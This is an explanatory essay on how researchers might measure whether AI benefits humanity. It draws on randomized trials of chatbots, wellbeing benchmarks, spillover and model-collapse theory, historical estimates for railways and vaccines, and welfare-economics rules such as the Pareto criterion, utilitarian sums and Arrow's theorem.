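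Patients with access to the chatbot, however, reported being less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, although only 13 per cent of patients answered the survey and some of the estimates are imprecise. Their doctors also found them less willing to follow advice, but easier to talk to. The chatbot would therefore have been rated well on avoided prescriptions but poorly on patient satisfaction. A longer trial that recorded blood pressure, complications or deaths could better show whether it improved patients' health.

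### Learning with and without AI

Learning is easier to test because researchers can take the AI away and see what students know. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) did this with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Students in half the computer rooms could use AI and were offered a ChatGPT account, while those in the other half were not allowed to use AI. Everyone then took a test without help, and another about a week later.

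Students in the other rooms answered 56.3 per cent of the first test's questions correctly, and students in the AI rooms scored 6.7 percentage points higher. That is 0.27 standard deviations, more than twice the median effect in a review of 747 trials in education. A week later the AI students were still 5.1 points ahead, so about 76 per cent of the gain had lasted. In a March 2026 draft, Contractor and Reyes put that share at about 110 per cent. They were comparing standard deviations instead of percentage points, and scores probably varied less on the second test, which had ten questions instead of five.

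Students' ratings of their own knowledge didn't reflect the gain. On a scale from 0 to 10, the two groups' average ratings after the session differed by only 0.02. But 88 per cent of those who used AI called it helpful. When Contractor and Reyes asked students in the AI rooms how much it had changed their test scores, the answers came close to the measured effect, while students in the other rooms overestimated how much it would have helped them. How far a survey can replace a test therefore depends on what it asks and who answers.

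Results also varied with how students used ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes classified about half of the AI users as working with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and about a third as having it do the work. Those who asked for explanations kept their higher test scores a week later, and their unaided essays tended to be better. Those who had it write for them submitted better essays that day, but the improvement was gone by the second session. The students chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated from the start.

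A field experiment in Turkish high schools had a worse result. According to Contractor and Reyes, pupils with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems in mathematics but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam taken without it. The practice problems alone would have suggested that GPT-4 was helping. The parents in the study by Bursztyn and colleagues read about a result of this kind. Mathematics practice is useful mainly because pupils do it themselves, whereas an undergraduate reading about gene editing for the first time can gain a lot from a clear explanation.

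Contractor and Reyes combined their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. This average depends on which experiments researchers chose to run, and several tested AI tutors with special safeguards or a teacher in the room. If most pupils at home use an ordinary chatbot to finish their homework sooner, the average effect across pupils could be negative even though the average across trials is positive. Contractor and Reyes make the same point about their own result in their March draft. They also found signs that stronger students gained more than weaker ones, which would make any benefit less broad.

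### Loneliness and wellbeing

The evidence on wellbeing is weaker. In 2025, Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to a text or voice version of ChatGPT and to a kind of conversation, such as one on personal or impersonal topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day reported more loneliness and more dependence on it, and they socialized less. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonelier people may have talked more to begin with. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people are better off with one than without.

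Four weeks may also be too short. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a review by researchers at Google, argue that a chatbot's benefits tend to come immediately and its harms later. A conversation relieves loneliness that same evening. But someone who gradually loses patience with friends who disagree with her or take a day to reply may not notice the change for a year, and may never connect it with the chatbot. The review also cites evidence that AI companions reduce chronic loneliness among people who already have a moderate number of friends, so the long-term effect could vary between people.

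A better trial would pay a random half of its participants to go without chatbots for several months and then ask everyone the ladder question. Economists have already run shorter trials like this with Facebook. Detecting an average effect of 0.1 would take about 12,500 people, far more than Fang and colleagues had. The trial still wouldn't detect slow changes in what people want from life, which could change how they answer the ladder question.

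### Scores from simulated conversations

Trials with people are slow. The students at Middlebury used GPT-4o in the spring of 2025, and developers had replaced it with much stronger models before the results came out. Benchmarks are faster, because researchers can run a standard set of tests on a new model within days. Two recent benchmarks score how well models support human flourishing.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. The benchmark has 809 metrics, each of which describes one kind of behaviour and labels it good or bad for people. In learning, for example, guiding a student's reasoning towards her own solution is labelled good. A program plays the user in a multi-turn conversation, and a language model then judges whether the behaviour occurred. The researchers ran 48,540 conversations, an average of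 six per metric for each model.

The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of evaluations and avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1 per cent. They did worst on learning and skills, where the figures were 45.9 and 16.3 per cent. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding harm and 15.9 for being helpful. Human experts checked some of the automated judge's verdicts, and the majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3 per cent of cases.

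Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that such tests let developers "anticipate how AI systems will affect individuals before those effects occur". That is a reasonable aim, and the metrics draw on published research about people. The website for the MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* goes further. It describes the project as the first open benchmark "measuring AI's impact on human well-being" and offers an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades for qualities such as "Promotes wellbeing". A food label lists how much salt is in a soup, but it took long studies of people to find out what salt does to the heart, and measuring AI's impact on well-being likewise requires studying people.

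ImpactBench scores conversations that involve no people, so it can't measure changes in anyone's wellbeing. The effect of a model's behaviour depends on what people do next. At Middlebury, the same ChatGPT produced lasting gains for students who asked for explanations but no lasting improvement in the essays of those who had it write for them. ChatGPT would write an essay on request, the kind of behaviour ImpactBench treats as a risk to learning, yet access to it raised the average test score. In the Turkish schools, ordinary GPT-4 did harm, as one would expect from such a metric. In the Chinese hospital, a chatbot's warnings about antibiotics would probably score well for safety, but Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether patients benefited from them.

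The scores also don't compare a model's advice with what people would have done without it. A model that gives mediocre advice about chest pain in 60 per cent of conversations may harm someone who would otherwise have called a doctor but help someone who has no doctor to call. Nor do the scores measure how often a problem occurs in real use, because an evaluation can include as many simulated conversations about a rare crisis as about a recipe. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed with the weights they gave to different metrics.

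The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard and colleagues built, has the same limits and is a narrower test. It consists of 1,229 questions, some from professional licensing exams and others asking for advice in realistic situations. Language models acting as experts grade the advice. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100. The benchmark covers six areas of life from Harvard's research on flourishing, which also underlies the Global Flourishing Study. Gloo, the company that directed the work, added a seventh, "faith and spirituality", based on research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Harvard's Tyler VanderWeele, who developed the original measure, regards religious community as a path to flourishing rather than a component of it.

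That choice affects the result because the total is a geometric mean, as in the HDI. A model that scores 80 in six areas and 40 in the seventh gets about 72 overall, but would get 80 without the seventh area. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge omissions including lost jobs, environmental damage and differences between cultures, so a model could score 100 even if companies using it dismissed half their staff.

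Aspen Digital wants benchmarks based on the Sustainable Development Goals, starting with food. Only 3.6 per cent of the 13,592 AI projects in a database for those goals concerned hunger, a goal that ranks among the most urgent in polls and expert surveys. Such benchmarks could draw researchers towards neglected problems. Aspen Digital distinguishes them from impact assessments, which are done after people have started using a system. Even if a model learns to recognize every maize disease, farmers still need a phone, a signal and money for treatment before it can improve anyone's diet.

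Researchers could test whether any of these scores predict benefit by randomly assigning half of several thousand people to a model with a high score and half to one with a low score, without telling them which. A year later, they would measure each group's health, learning and life ratings. If the two groups fared alike, the score would be a poor proxy for benefit, even if experts had chosen its metrics carefully.

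## Separating AI's effect from everything else

The trials at the Chinese hospital and the American college measured how AI affected the people who got it while almost everyone around them carried on as before. A claim about humanity concerns what happens when most people have AI at once. If one person's use of AI changes other people's lives, the effect measured in even a perfectly run trial can differ from the effect of widespread use.

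### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define a treatment's effect on a person as the difference between two *potential outcomes*, one with the treatment and one without. Suppose the job-seeker with the cover letter would find work after 10 weeks with a chatbot and after 14 weeks without one. The chatbot saves her 4 weeks, but nobody can observe that effect because she can live through only one of the two searches. A randomized trial compares groups instead. If chance decides which 500 of 1,000 job-seekers get a chatbot, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their average search times estimates the chatbot's average effect.

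Saying that the job-seeker would need 10 weeks with a chatbot assumes that the answer doesn't depend on who else has one. Statisticians call this assumption *no interference*. It is usually safe for blood-pressure pills, since one patient's pill doesn't affect other patients, but not for job applications. If ten people apply for the same post and each may or may not have a chatbot, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and the job-seeker could fare differently in each.

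### Own use and other people's use

A simple model allows for one kind of interference:

Y = a + tD + gS

Here Y is how well a person's life goes, and a is how well it would go if nobody used AI. D is 1 if she uses AI and 0 if she doesn't, and S is the share of people who use it, from 0 to 1. The effect of her own use is t. The spillover, g, is how much her life changes when everyone else goes from not using AI to using it.

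A trial compares users with non-users in the same world, so S is the same for both groups:

(a + t + gS) − (a + gS) = t

The spillover cancels out, but moving from a world without AI to one where everybody uses it raises both D and S from 0 to 1, so the effect of universal adoption is t + g.

Suppose t is +5 and g is −8. The table shows how people fare compared with a world without AI.

| Share of people using AI | Users | Non-users | Average person | Result of a trial |
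|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | +5 | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Half | +1 | −4 | −1.5 | +5 |
| Everyone | −3 | (−8 for anyone who stopped) | −3 | +5 |

Suppose each person is 5 points better off using AI than not, whatever others do, but everyone is 3 points worse off than if nobody used it. Nobody has a reason to stop, even though everyone loses. Students who stayed on TikTok but would have paid to have it switched off for the whole campus were in a similar position. More trials comparing users with non-users wouldn't reveal the 3-point loss, because they would only estimate the 5-point gain more precisely.

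Trials can miss benefits in the same way. If g is +8 instead of −8, every trial still finds +5, but universal adoption makes everyone 13 better off. The gap is widest when users gain nothing. Suppose AI helps chemists find better drugs. A trial that gave AI to half the chemists and then compared how the two groups rated their lives might find no effect, because nearly all the benefit goes to patients.

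In practice, spillovers don't necessarily grow in proportion to the share of people who use AI, and the value of using AI can itself depend on how many others do. The relevant group also varies. A job-seeker is affected by the share of her rivals who use AI, and those rivals may all live in one city, whereas a new drug developed with AI can help patients on the other side of the world.

### A trial that measured both

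Researchers can estimate spillovers by varying the share of people who get the treatment. Crepon, Duflo and colleagues did this in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013), using a French programme that helped young, educated job-seekers find work. They randomly assigned each of the 235 participating local labour markets to give places to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of eligible people, then randomly chose who got them.

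The programme helped job-seekers write CVs, find vacancies and prepare for interviews, much as a chatbot now does. In areas where it ran, people without a place could be worse off than people in areas with no programme, and that difference measures the spillover. Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) gave early results in slides with the same title, which show the programme's effect, in percentage points, on unemployed people's chances of having a lasting fixed-term job after six months.

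| Group | Effect of getting a place | Effect of living in a programme area | Net effect on those with a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +2.8 | −0.9 | +1.9 |
| Women | +1.6 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Men | +5.1 | −3.9 | +1.2 |
| Men in the most crowded job markets | +8.9 | −10.6 | −1.7 |

An ordinary trial among the men would have shown a gain of 5.1 points, but their net gain over men in areas without the programme was only 1.2 points. In the most crowded markets, it would have shown a gain of 8.9 points, the largest of any group, even though this was the only group with a negative net effect. Neither net effect is precise enough to distinguish from zero, and there was no clear spillover among women. But for men, a large part of the apparent benefit came at the expense of other job-seekers.

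The spillovers in the table are averages for areas where only some eligible people had a place, so they correspond to gS, not g. If the loss grew with the share, the net effect of helping everyone would be worse. The slides include an estimate that the programme created about twice as many jobs for participants as other people lost because of it. Crepon and colleagues were less favourable in the published article, concluding that the gains were temporary and that the programme had "very little net benefits".

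Researchers repeating this trial with AI would struggle to find places where no one uses it, because anyone with a phone can open a free chatbot. They could still raise use by different amounts in different towns by paying for subscriptions and training. This would let them measure spillovers within each town but not those between towns, as when an employer receives hundreds of AI-written applications from elsewhere.

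### A theory of collective loss

Some spillovers could pass through the AI models themselves, which millions of people share. *Model collapse* is the loss of variety and accuracy that can occur when developers train a model on earlier models' output. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) use a mathematical model to study how this could affect a society in which everyone makes sensible choices. Their result is theoretical and doesn't rest on data about anyone's welfare.

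In one model, people work in pairs, for example on a report, and both partners benefit equally from whatever either contributes. Each person can do their share themselves, have AI do it, or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort than doing the work oneself. At first AI's work is as good as a person's, but the quality falls as more people use AI. Over time, people copy whichever choice works best for others.

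In one of the paper's examples, doing the work yourself costs 2 in effort and is worth 2.25 to each partner. Using AI costs 1.5. Its work is also worth 2.25 to each partner while hardly anyone uses it, but would be worth only 1.25 if everyone did. Without AI, everybody does the work and gets

2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5

The first person to use AI saves 0.5 in effort and loses nothing, so she gets 3. As others follow, the quality of AI work falls, until half of the people use AI and the saving in effort no longer makes up for the lower quality. By then AI's work is worth 1.75 to each partner, and everyone gets 2.25, which is less than the 2.5 they had before AI.

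In the final state, people who do their own work put in as much effort as they did before AI, but their partners' work is worse on average, so they are worse off. AI users must fare exactly the same, or some people would switch. A trial at that point would therefore find no difference between users and non-users, although both had lost 0.25.

Baumann and colleagues prove that this happens with any task that people would do without AI, as long as collapse is strong enough that some people still do it themselves. They suggest journalism and fiction as possible examples. But AI raises welfare in tasks that nobody would do without it, such as transcribing every meeting. They also show that people who use AI for the second kind of task could start using it for the first out of habit.

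The paper's conclusion that society would be better off without generative AI in the first kind of work is based on comparing unrestricted use with no use. The paper's formula implies that the harm comes from overuse, since a little AI would help even in the example above, where average welfare peaks at about 2.53 when one person in eight uses it.

It is also doubtful that AI must get worse as more people use it. Developers can filter their training data or pay people to write new material, and they can keep selling an old model if a new one turns out worse. The old model would gradually go out of date, but that is probably a milder problem than the decline in the equations. So far, models have improved a great deal while AI-written text has spread. Baumann and colleagues call their mathematical model "intentionally stylized", and its result depends on a strength of collapse that nobody has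 measured.

Other theories have the same gap. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, suppose that AI content makes good work harder to find. In their model, more AI raises welfare steadily if this clutter bothers people only a little, but eventually lowers it if the clutter bothers them a lot. They chose their simulation's settings so that some human creators would survive and others would not. Theories like these can suggest where a negative g might come from, but they can't establish whether g is negative.

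### The missing intercept

If model collapse did occur, people in every town would have the same worse models, so a comparison of towns would not show the harm. Nor would a comparison show any other effect shared by all the places or groups in it. The shared effect is called the *missing intercept*, after the intercept in the graph of a straight line.

Suppose a town's outcome depends on AI use in the town and on AI use in the whole country:

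outcome = a + 10 × (share in the town) − 12 × (share in the country)

Suppose two towns would be equally well off without AI. Universal use within a town would raise its outcome by 10, but universal use across the country would lower every town's outcome by 12. Half the country uses AI, so each town loses 6. In Northtown 80 per cent of people use it, which adds 8 and leaves the town 2 better off than it would be without AI. In Southtown 20 per cent do, which adds only 2 and leaves the town 4 worse off. The towns differ by 6 across a gap of 60 percentage points in AI use, so a researcher who extends that pattern from no use to universal use would predict a gain of 10, when the true effect would be a loss of 2. If the national effect were +12 instead, universal use would bring a gain of 22, but the towns would still differ by 6 because the national effect is the same in both.

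On a graph of outcomes against town use, the researcher can see the line's slope, 10, and its intercept (the height at which it starts), a − 6. But she can't tell how much of the intercept is due to AI, because nobody has observed a.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 19 per cent gap between young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs and in other jobs, but this gap leaves out any effect AI had equally on all occupations. It would be the same if AI had also raised youth employment by 3 per cent in every occupation, perhaps by making services cheaper and people richer, or if AI had lowered it by 3 per cent in every occupation.

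Comparing larger units captures more of AI's effect. A comparison of countries can include AI's effect on national interest rates or electricity prices, which a comparison of towns in the same country can't. But countries differ in many more ways than towns do, and there are far fewer of them. If an effect reaches the whole world, such as a new cure that every country adopts, there is no unaffected country to compare with.

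### Rollouts, bans and outages

When researchers can't run a trial, they often look for a *natural experiment*, an event that gives some people AI or takes it away for reasons unrelated to how they were doing.

A company may give an AI tool to one team in January and to another in April, and researchers can compare the two while only one has it. The comparison is misleading if managers start with their best team, or if the first team's extra output creates work for the second. A less obvious mistake can occur when the effect grows over time. Suppose the January team produces 2 extra units a day in March and 6 in May, after learning to use the tool well, while the April team produces 2 extra units a day in May. A researcher who uses the January team as a steady benchmark, because it had the tool throughout, sees it improve by 4 between March and May while the April team improves by only 2.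 She concludes that the tool reduced output by 2 units a day, even though it raised output in both teams.

Researchers can avoid that mistake by comparing teams that have the tool only with teams that don't have it yet. But this comparison is no longer possible once every team has the tool, and by then slow effects such as the loss of skills may have barely begun.

A ban can change AI use across a whole country at once. In late March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Because people lost access at the same time as those around them, comparing Italy with Spain could in principle capture spillovers between Italians as well as the effect of each person's own use.

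But the ban came only four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Italians could get around it by hiding their location. If 5 per cent of workers relied on ChatGPT and each produced 4 per cent less without it, national output would have fallen by 0.2 per cent for a month, which would be very hard to detect in monthly statistics. Losing a tool is also different from never having had it. An office that has let its translators go may struggle during a ban even though it managed well before chatbots existed, which would make AI look more valuable than it is. A similar ban today would affect many more people, but four weeks would still be too short to show what AI does to medicine or to a generation of junior employees.

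Outages are short. If a chatbot fails for an afternoon, users can switch to a rival or wait until the next morning. Measuring only the code that programmers wrote that afternoon would overestimate what the chatbot was worth to them.

When no single country is similar enough to serve as a comparison, economists can combine several into a *synthetic control*. Suppose an index of output stands at 90 in Italy, 100 in Spain and 80 in Portugal before a ban in Italy. The average of Spain and Portugal is also 90. If that average then rises to 92 while Italy reaches 91, the estimated effect of the ban is −1. In practice, economists choose the weights so that the weighted average closely follows the country being studied over a long period before the event.

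Synthetic controls, which compare a country with a weighted mix of unaffected countries, can work for a ban in one country, but there are no suitable countries to combine for AI as a whole. Very few Malawians have used AI, but no mix of countries like Malawi would have tracked the American economy before ChatGPT. AI can also affect Malawians who have never used it, through world prices and foreign aid budgets.

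### What railways saved

Economic historians had the same problem with American railways in the nineteenth century. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, point out that the growing network may have affected every county, directly or indirectly. The economic historian Robert Fogel had avoided comparing regions in the 1960s by asking what it would have cost to move the same goods without trains. He called the difference the *social saving*. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, gives the formula, which in words is

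social saving = (unit cost without the technology − unit cost with it) × quantity with it

If a million people get something for $8 instead of $10, the social saving is $2 million.

Fogel's result depended heavily on what he thought would have replaced the trains. With horse-drawn wagons as the only alternative, the social saving in 1890 would have exceeded a third of national income. But America also had canals and rivers, and with those as alternatives, the saving on farm products shipped between regions was only about 1 per cent. For all freight, Fogel's upper limit was 4.7 per cent of national product. He also studied the terrain as a canal engineer would to work out where people would have dug more canals without railways, and planned 37 with a total length of 5,000 miles.

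He also argued that the railways' dominance didn't prove their importance. If trains had been slightly cheaper than canal boats and otherwise identical, they would have taken nearly all the traffic while saving very little. Leunig adds that the busiest lines were not the most valuable. Another historian, Albert Fishlow, found that trunk lines accounted for only 8 per cent of the total saving, because most of them ran where boats already provided good service. Likewise, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could be only slightly better than a search engine for most of their questions.

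The social saving can overstate the gain to consumers because it assumes that they would have bought just as much at the old price. For example, a tourist who has a chatbot translate 100 signs and menus would never have paid an interpreter $20 for each, so the chatbot did not save her $2,000. If spending on a product stays constant when its price falls to a tenth, the gain to consumers is only 26 per cent of the social saving. If the price instead falls by 94 per cent, which is Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of the yearly fall in the price of AI output, the gain is about 18 per cent of the social saving.

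The social saving can also be too low, because cheap transport changed other industries. The retailer Sears could send out a 786-page catalogue in 1897 because trains delivered its goods quickly and reliably, and the company's size helped it cut costs. In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) estimated this kind of effect by using manufacturing census data to compare counties by how much the railways had improved their access to customers, workers and materials between 1860 and 1880. They define a county's productivity as the value of its output minus the cost of producing it. An improvement in access that was one standard deviation larger raised a county's productivity by 20 per cent relative to other counties.

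Hornbeck and Rotemberg warn that these relative effects "are not sufficient" to find the national effect. The railways moved production between counties and also increased the workers and capital available to the whole country. To recover the second effect, a missing intercept, the researchers used a *structural model*, a set of equations for how businesses, workers and trade respond to transport costs. They fitted the equations to the data and solved them again with the railways removed.

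Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that without railways, America's national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 per cent lower if the population had stayed the same. They add this to a 2.7 per cent loss from more expensive transport, a figure they take from Fogel. If workers had instead been as well off as they were with railways, and fewer had come to America, the loss would have been 27 per cent. The two estimates use the same data and differ only in whether the researchers held population or workers' well-being constant. Both cover only America, and the world's loss would have been smaller because immigrants who stayed away would have worked elsewhere.

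These estimates are possible because a ton of wheat is the same whether it travels by train or by boat, and because records of freight rates and quantities survive. Few uses of AI have a predecessor that did the same thing at a known price. The alternative to AI is also harder to describe. Fogel could plan canals with technology that engineers already understood, but for AI someone would have to work out what search engines, software and medicines people would have developed in the 2020s if talent and hundreds of billions of dollars had gone elsewhere. Economists' estimates for railways, which stopped being new more than a century ago, still differ by a factor of several, so a precise total for AI is unlikely any time soon.

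### How researchers counted the lives vaccines saved

An impressive precedent is an estimate that vaccines prevented 154 million deaths in the 50 years after the World Health Organization (WHO) began a vaccination programme in 1974. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2024) compares what happened in 194 countries with a hypothetical world in which nobody had received vaccines against 14 diseases since 1974.

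The estimate combines 22 models. For measles and polio, the researchers simulated how infections would have spread through each country with and without vaccination. For tetanus and three other diseases, they started from recorded deaths and worked backwards. Suppose a disease killed 200 children in a country where 80 per cent had received a vaccine that prevents 90 per cent of deaths. The vaccine cut the country's deaths by 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent, so without it there would have been

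200 ÷ (1 − 0.72) ≈ 714 deaths

and the vaccine prevented about 514. The actual calculations also allow for age and for protection that wears off. Measles vaccination alone accounts for 93.7 million of the 154 million deaths.

For most of the diseases, spillovers are a large part of the benefit, because a child who doesn't catch measles can't pass it on. This spillover is a positive g, and it can make a trial misleading. Suppose 90 of every 100 children used to catch measles. Once nearly every child has had the vaccine, perhaps 2 of every 100 unvaccinated children catch it, and almost no vaccinated children do. A trial would find that the vaccine prevents about 2 cases per 100 children, although there would be 90 if nobody were vaccinated. Shattock and colleagues could include the protection of unvaccinated people because epidemiologists understand how infections spread.

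The researchers also calculated how much of a historical improvement the vaccines had caused, which Altman and Pachocki did not do for electricity. Infant mortality fell greatly between 1974 and 2024. The researchers compared the actual fall with what would have happened without vaccination, and attribute 40 per cent of it to vaccines.

The 154 million total has no valid margin of error because the researchers couldn't carry the uncertainty in all their sources through to the final figure. For a smaller set of diseases and countries between 2000 and 2030, *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens* puts the number of deaths prevented at 69 million, with a range of 52 to 88 million. The WHO funded the 2024 study and employs several of its authors, although the study reports that the funder had no role in the analysis. The true number is still unlikely to be small, because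 the vaccines' effectiveness and the diseases' death rates are well established.

The estimate was possible because the question was narrow. Death is a clear outcome that most people agree is bad, countries record how many children get each vaccine, and a dose of measles vaccine does much the same thing in Peru as in Pakistan. Shattock and colleagues left out the wider economic benefits because it is harder to determine how much of them vaccination caused. Such wider economic effects are a large part of the claim that AI benefits humanity.

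AI use also has no standard unit like a vaccine dose. An hour with a chatbot can mean a student working through a proof or a swindler writing to pensioners, and the model may be different next month. For a single use with a clear outcome, such as a program that looks for tumours in breast scans, researchers could count the scans, test how many cancers the program finds, follow the patients and estimate lives saved much as Shattock and colleagues did. The same calculation for AI as a whole would need an effect for every important use, including the harmful ones, and a model of how each use affects people who never chose it. Unlike epidemiologists studying measles, economists have no tested model of these indirect effects for a labour market in which everyone has a chatbot.

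## Whose gains count and how they are added

Even if researchers could list exactly how AI had affected each person alive, they would still need a social welfare function to weigh some people's gains against others' losses. Reasonable functions can produce opposite answers from the same list.

### Five readings of "all of humanity"

"AI benefits all of humanity" could mean that everyone gains, that nobody loses, that most people gain, that the worst-off gain, or that the total rises. Imagine a world of 100 people, ten with an income of $100,000 and ninety with $5,000. AI adds $1,000 to each high income and takes $50 from each low one. The total change is

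10 × $1,000 − 90 × $50 = +$5,500

People gain $55 on average, but the median change is a loss of $50. The claim is therefore true if it means the total rises, and false on the other four readings.

As with the dollar valuations of chatbots, a plain total ignores that a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists therefore often add up the logarithms of incomes instead. Logarithms give equal weight to equal percentage changes, and in this example ten people gain 1 per cent while ninety lose 1 per cent:

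10 × ln(1.01) + 90 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80

The sum of the logarithms would stay the same only if each of the ten gained about $9,500 instead of $1,000. Small changes to the example make other readings true.

| | Ten gain $1,000, ninety lose $50 | Ten gain $1,000, ninety stay the same | Ten lose $1,000, ninety gain $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | No | No | No |
| Nobody loses | No | Yes | No |
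| Most people gain | No | No | Yes |
| The worst-off gain | No | No | Yes |
| Total income | +$5,500 | +$10,000 | −$5,500 |
| Sum of log incomes | −0.8 | +0.1 | +0.8 |

The strictest readings cannot realistically be met in a population of eight billion, since a single translator who loses her job and never recovers would make "nobody loses" false. Broad benefit requires only that most people gain, but the original example still falls far short of it.

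Some critics take "all" to mean equal gains. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Can’t Benefit All of Humanity*, a commentary from around the time of GPT-4's release, reads OpenAI's mission as implicitly promising equality. It expects new technology to disrupt poor people's lives first and later to benefit the rich more, but accepts that everyone benefits after enough time. If everyone does, AI would eventually benefit all of humanity on even the strictest of the five readings, so the commentary's title claims more than its argument supports.

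### The Pareto criterion and compensation

Near the end of the nineteenth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto proposed a test that avoids comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, according to Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice*. In its usual modern form, called the Pareto criterion, one world is better than another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Few people object to a change that passes this test, but hardly any large change passes it. The test can't rank the two worlds in the example, and it couldn't rank them even if 99 people gained $10,000 each and one person lost $1.

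Unanimous support can also rest on mistaken expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes two people who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chances of winning. If all 100 people in the earlier example expected to be among the ten winners, they would all vote for AI, and ninety would regret it.

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that covers many more cases. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do so. Each of the ten winners could pay $540 into a fund, and each of the ninety losers could receive $60 from it. Each winner would keep $460 of the gain and each loser would end up $10 ahead, so AI passes the test.

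Defenders of the Kaldor-Hicks test want to judge total gains separately from how they are divided, which a government can change through taxes. They also expect that someone who loses from one policy will probably gain from another. Both defences are weaker for AI than for a new motorway. If the winners live in California and the losers in Manila, no government can tax the winners to pay the losers, and a technology that affects so many kinds of work could make the same people lose repeatedly. Compensation that the ninety could have received but didn't does not help them buy food. If they were actually compensated, all five readings would be true and the choice between them wouldn't matter.

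### Adding up wellbeing

Utilitarians add up people's wellbeing instead of their money. The economist John Harsanyi defended this in the 1950s with a thought experiment in which you choose between two worlds without knowing who you will be, with an equal chance of being each person. He argued that a rational person would pick the world with the higher average wellbeing, which is also the one with the higher total if both worlds have the same number of people. In the example, the world with AI would give you a 10 per cent chance of gaining $1,000 and a 90 per cent chance of losing $50. If wellbeing depends on the logarithm of income, a rational person would choose the world without AI.

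He also proved a theorem. Suppose that each person's preferences, and society's, follow the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. Then a weighted sum can represent society's preferences:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here each u is one person's utility, and each a is the weight that person gets. The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Giving everyone equal weight requires judging that people matter equally and measuring their utilities on a common scale. Critics object that economists infer these utilities from choices between gambles, and those choices reflect a person's attitude to risk as well as how well off she is.

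Another objection is that a sum ignores how wellbeing is distributed, so two people with wellbeing of 11 and 1 count the same as two people with 6 each. *Prioritarians* give extra weight to gains for people who are worse off, for example by adding up the square roots of wellbeing. Suppose one person's wellbeing rises from 100 to 121 and another's falls from 25 to 16. The total rises by 12, but the square roots add up to 15 both before (10 + 5) and after (11 + 4), so a prioritarian using this rule would be indifferent. The logarithms in the income example account for how little an extra dollar adds to a rich person's wellbeing, whereas prioritarians give extra weight to the wellbeing of worse-off people even after accounting for that.

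The *maximin* rule goes further and ranks worlds only by how the worst-off person fares. The philosopher John Rawls defended a version of this rule for basic goods such as income and liberties, not for wellbeing. Maximin protects the ninety in the example, but it would also reject a cure for cancer if the cure left the worst-off person slightly worse off.

### What people are able to do

The economist Amartya Sen rejects income as a sufficient measure of how people are doing. In *Poverty analysis should go beyond income level*, he notes that the traditional measure of poverty counts people with incomes below a line. In the example, AI makes ninety people poorer, but the count stays at ninety if the line is $6,000 and rises from zero to ninety if the line is $4,980.

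Sen proposes looking at people's *capabilities*, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as staying healthy, reading, or taking part in public life. Two people with the same income can have very different capabilities if one of them has to pay for a wheelchair and a carer. Satisfaction is an unreliable substitute because people can adapt to having little. A woman who never learned to read may rate her life the same before and after she gets an app that reads letters aloud, even though she can now deal with her landlord without a neighbour's help.

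OpenAI's aim of "human empowerment" resembles Sen's view. But someone has to decide which capabilities count and how much each one matters. If AI makes medical advice easier to get and privacy harder to keep, a list of capabilities isn't enough to determine whether people can do more overall.

Sen also showed that a ranking based on preferences can conflict with people's rights. His example involves a scandalous novel, but the same conflict can arise with a chatbot. Suppose Ann's first choice is that Ben uses the chatbot, her second is that she uses it, and her last is that neither does. Ben's first choice is that neither uses it, his second is that he does, and his last is that Ann does. If each person has the right to decide whether to use it themselves, Ann using it ranks above neither using it, and neither using it ranks above Ben using it. But both would rather have Ben use it than Ann,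 so the ranking goes in a circle.

### Arrow's theorem

One way to avoid choosing between these rules would be to ask people to rank the possible worlds and combine their rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this has a severe limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for a method of combining rankings:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
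- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers x to y, x ranks above y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

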